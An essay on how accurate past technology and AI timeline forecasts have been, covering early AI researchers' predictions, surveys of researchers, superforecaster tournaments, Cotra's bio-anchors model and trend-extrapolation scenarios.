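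Kurzweil's mistakes are relevant here because he reasons from trends, a method that later served AI forecasters well. He expected other fields to show the accelerating growth he saw in computer chips. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would add more than a year every year within a decade. The true figure in 2001 was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up. Although he based his forecast on a trend, he was still arguing from a fast case, because he applied the pace of an unusually fast technology to medicine.

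For contrast, the reviewer added some people remembered as good forecasters, and admitted that this choice was not independent. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, had a perfect record. He looked for people making dramatic predictions and bet against them, in effect betting on the base rate. In January 2023 he bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his economics exams before 2029. Two months later OpenAI's GPT-4 got an A on one, and Caplan said he expected to lose.

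### Fusion, cancer, cars and vaccines

Single cases can show how each approach fails, but not which one wins more often. In January 1971, President Nixon modeled his campaign against cancer on two of the most famous fast cases, calling for the same effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon". Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, objected that this was like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising for twenty years. It has since fallen by about a third because of earlier detection, better treatment and less smoking.

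Fusion power had an even closer precedent. Fission had gone from a bomb to a power station in nine years, and the United States tested its first full-scale fusion bomb in 1952. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades, which allowed more than twice as long as fission had taken. In December 2022 scientists in California got more energy from a fusion reaction than their lasers had delivered to the fuel, but no fusion plant yet supplies an electricity grid.

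Driverless cars also made startling early progress. In 2004 the US military's research agency held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best entry covered about 7 miles of a roughly 150-mile course. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only around Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo took roughly five more years to reach hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week.

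People who relied on the historical record greatly underestimated how quickly Covid-19 vaccines would arrive. The fastest vaccine before 2020 was for mumps, which took about four years from the isolation of the virus to approval in 1967. A forecaster using that precedent would have expected no Covid-19 vaccine before 2024. Britain authorised one on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

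Anthony Fauci, the American government's leading infectious disease specialist, said early in 2020 that a vaccine might take 12 to 18 months, which many people thought too hopeful. He could say this without a fast precedent because researchers already knew from related viruses which protein to target, and governments could pay companies to overlap their trials and start manufacturing before the results came in. Fauci had a good idea of what steps remained, whereas Nixon's campaigners and Bhabha did not, and the carmakers badly underestimated how long it would take to deal with rare situations on the road.

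### AI forecasts that were too fast

Early AI researchers made some very bad forecasts, though not always the ones people quote. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date to 1994, give or take ten years.

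Good argued partly from a fast case. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only about a million of them. He inferred that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from there to a baby, and then to Isaac Newton, would be mostly a matter of money. Others were confident because of chess, thinking that a program that played it brilliantly would have captured the essence of human thought.

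The most famous bad forecast is a doubtful quotation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The reporter also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor could explore the moon alone. Sceptics who repeat the quotation have reason to check it as carefully as they would a story about the Wright brothers.

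A survey is fairer evidence than a quotation. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would have adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Nearly three in five therefore wrongly expected it by 2022.

Muehlhauser found that few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, partly because the field had learned from its failures. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow jobs. The common complaint that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines in a decade or two is therefore exaggerated. In 1977 John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, said that human-level AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and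 would take between five and 500 years.

More recent forecasts have also been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Six months later that was roughly true of parts of his own company, but programmers elsewhere were still writing most of their own code. Both men were right about the direction of change, but they underestimated how long it takes for a new ability to affect what most people do.

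### AI forecasts that were too slow

The early mistakes made caution respectable, and cautious forecasts did well for decades before they began to fail. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters' median for mid-2025 was 52%, with a range of about 40 to 60%. Steinhardt had expected the problems to stay hard for years and was surprised that the forecast was so high. A Google model reached 50% in June 2022, three years early, and by early 2025 another model had scored 97.3% on a 500-question sample. The forecasting website made it difficult to enter wide ranges, so the forecasters may have been less certain than they looked, but their median was still far too low.

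Harder tests have not lasted either. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of research-style math problems, in late 2024, and Terence Tao said that its hardest questions would probably remain beyond AI for at least several years. Epoch later added an even harder tier. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), QbitAI reported that the best score on this tier had reached 97.6%, up from about 5% at its launch 14 months earlier, in July 2025.

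The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most careful test of who expected this. In its 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists forecast hundreds of developments that might affect humanity's survival. The superforecasters had earned that title through unusually accurate forecasts on other subjects. The institute scored the first batch of forecasts in 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred. MMLU tests knowledge across academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

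| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad result was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030, but AI systems reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters had learned on other questions that dramatic things usually don't happen soon. This expectation hurt their AI forecasts but would have helped them on some other technologies. For example, both groups expected hydrogen made with clean electricity to get cheaper than it did, and companies to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they have. Across all the questions scored so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

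Surveys of AI researchers show a similar change. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored forecasts that Katja Grace had collected in 2016 from 352 researchers, who gave dates for 32 milestones such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. By 2023, six of their dates had proved too early and six too late. For Grace's 2022 survey, he found that nine milestones had arrived sooner than the researchers expected and none later.

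The zero is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because no milestone could have been late yet. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date in the second survey was 2024, for beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. This is right truncation again, and it makes any recent set of forecasts look too cautious.

The researchers' own probabilities are better evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. Well-calibrated forecasters should expect about three such surprises at most among 32 milestones. But five of the nine arrived with ChatGPT, so those five are closer to one surprise than to five separate ones.

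Some of the researchers' answers also show that they did not know how far their own field had advanced. They did not expect AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, although Alexander's judges thought a program had reached that level in 2019. Three months before ChatGPT's release, they put the five ChatGPT milestones four to ten years away. These answers are good evidence for Yudkowsky's explanation of why experts say "fifty years".

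Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the date. If so, the forecast date should move a year later for every year that passes. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the typical milestone moved three years later. But the date by which researchers expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top journals moved earlier, from 2066 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2022 survey. An AI disproved Erdős's distance conjecture in May 2026.

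### The wrong growth rate

The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s was based on computing power rather than researchers' impressions. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a model known as "bio anchors", which estimated how much computing power it might take to train a human-level AI. The estimates were based on biological comparisons, such as the computing done by a human brain or by all the animals in evolutionary history. She then calculated when AI companies would be able to afford that much. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

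Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that most of Ajeya Cotra's assumptions have held up well. AI has improved mainly through more computing power and more efficient use of it, and her estimate of how much companies would spend was close. But she was badly wrong about how fast algorithms would improve, as a comparison with Epoch AI's later measurements shows.

| Yearly growth | Cotra's estimate | Epoch AI's measurement |
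|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Combined | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Small differences in yearly growth rates become large over decades. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times more effective computing than the best system of 2020 used. Growth of 3.6 times a year would reach that in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year in less than 12. The published models are more complicated. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development, gave a median of 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

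Cotra's low figure came from a base rate. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that researchers in 2019 needed 44 times less computing than in 2012 to match AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Studies of other kinds of software had found similar or slower rates. She then lowered the yearly rate to about 1.3, partly because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow test but not to a general system that does not exist yet.

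Both steps made Cotra's estimate less accurate. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of her error came from using image recognition as the guide, and a third from the cautious adjustment. Researchers had already found most of the big compute savings for matching AlexNet, which was an easy problem, but many remained to be found at the frontier of AI. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

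The model also treated some uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out. This helps to explain why it gave less than a 10% chance to human-level AI arriving as early as many forecasters now consider most likely. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but using the model to predict the growth of effective computing would have produced an error of almost a factor of three in the first year and more than 200 after five.

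### What the better forecasters used

None of the more accurate AI forecasts relied on analogies to aeroplanes or nuclear reactors. Cotra's model, with its growth rates corrected, extrapolates AI's own trends. So does *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the future that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. He reasoned from how AI models had improved as companies made them larger, and foresaw the excitement about chatbots more than a year before ChatGPT. Some of his predictions were still too slow. He expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

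Yudkowsky is a partial exception. He had used flight and fission to argue that experts cannot see breakthroughs coming, and he rejected Cotra's dates as too late. He reasoned that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, the many people looking for better ones would probably find them sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was right to expect earlier dates, but the reason turned out to be the faster growth of existing methods. The fast cases gave him good reason to distrust the experts' dates but no way to calculate a better one.

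Base rates can also come from AI's own history, as people pointed out when they looked back at the MATH forecast. One rejected reference classes for superhuman AI, much as Bensinger had. Another agreed but replied that benchmarks do have a reference class, since there have been dozens and a forecaster can look up how long each took to go from launch to a near-perfect score. That class needs constant updating. MATH lasted almost four years and the hardest tier of FrontierMath lasted 14 months, so a forecaster who used the first to predict the second would have guessed about three times too long.

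Forecasters who combine past frequencies with current information do better than forecasts based on the frequencies alone. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule, which uses only how often an event has happened before. The site's forecasts were better on every kind of question, but their advantage was smaller on the 56 questions about AI (0.88 points, compared with 1.25 overall). AI may be harder to forecast, or the site may have asked harder questions about it.

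Extending a trend can also produce forecasts that are too fast. Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, used the same approach as his 2021 story and included measurable predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project graded them and found that progress on those measures had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted.
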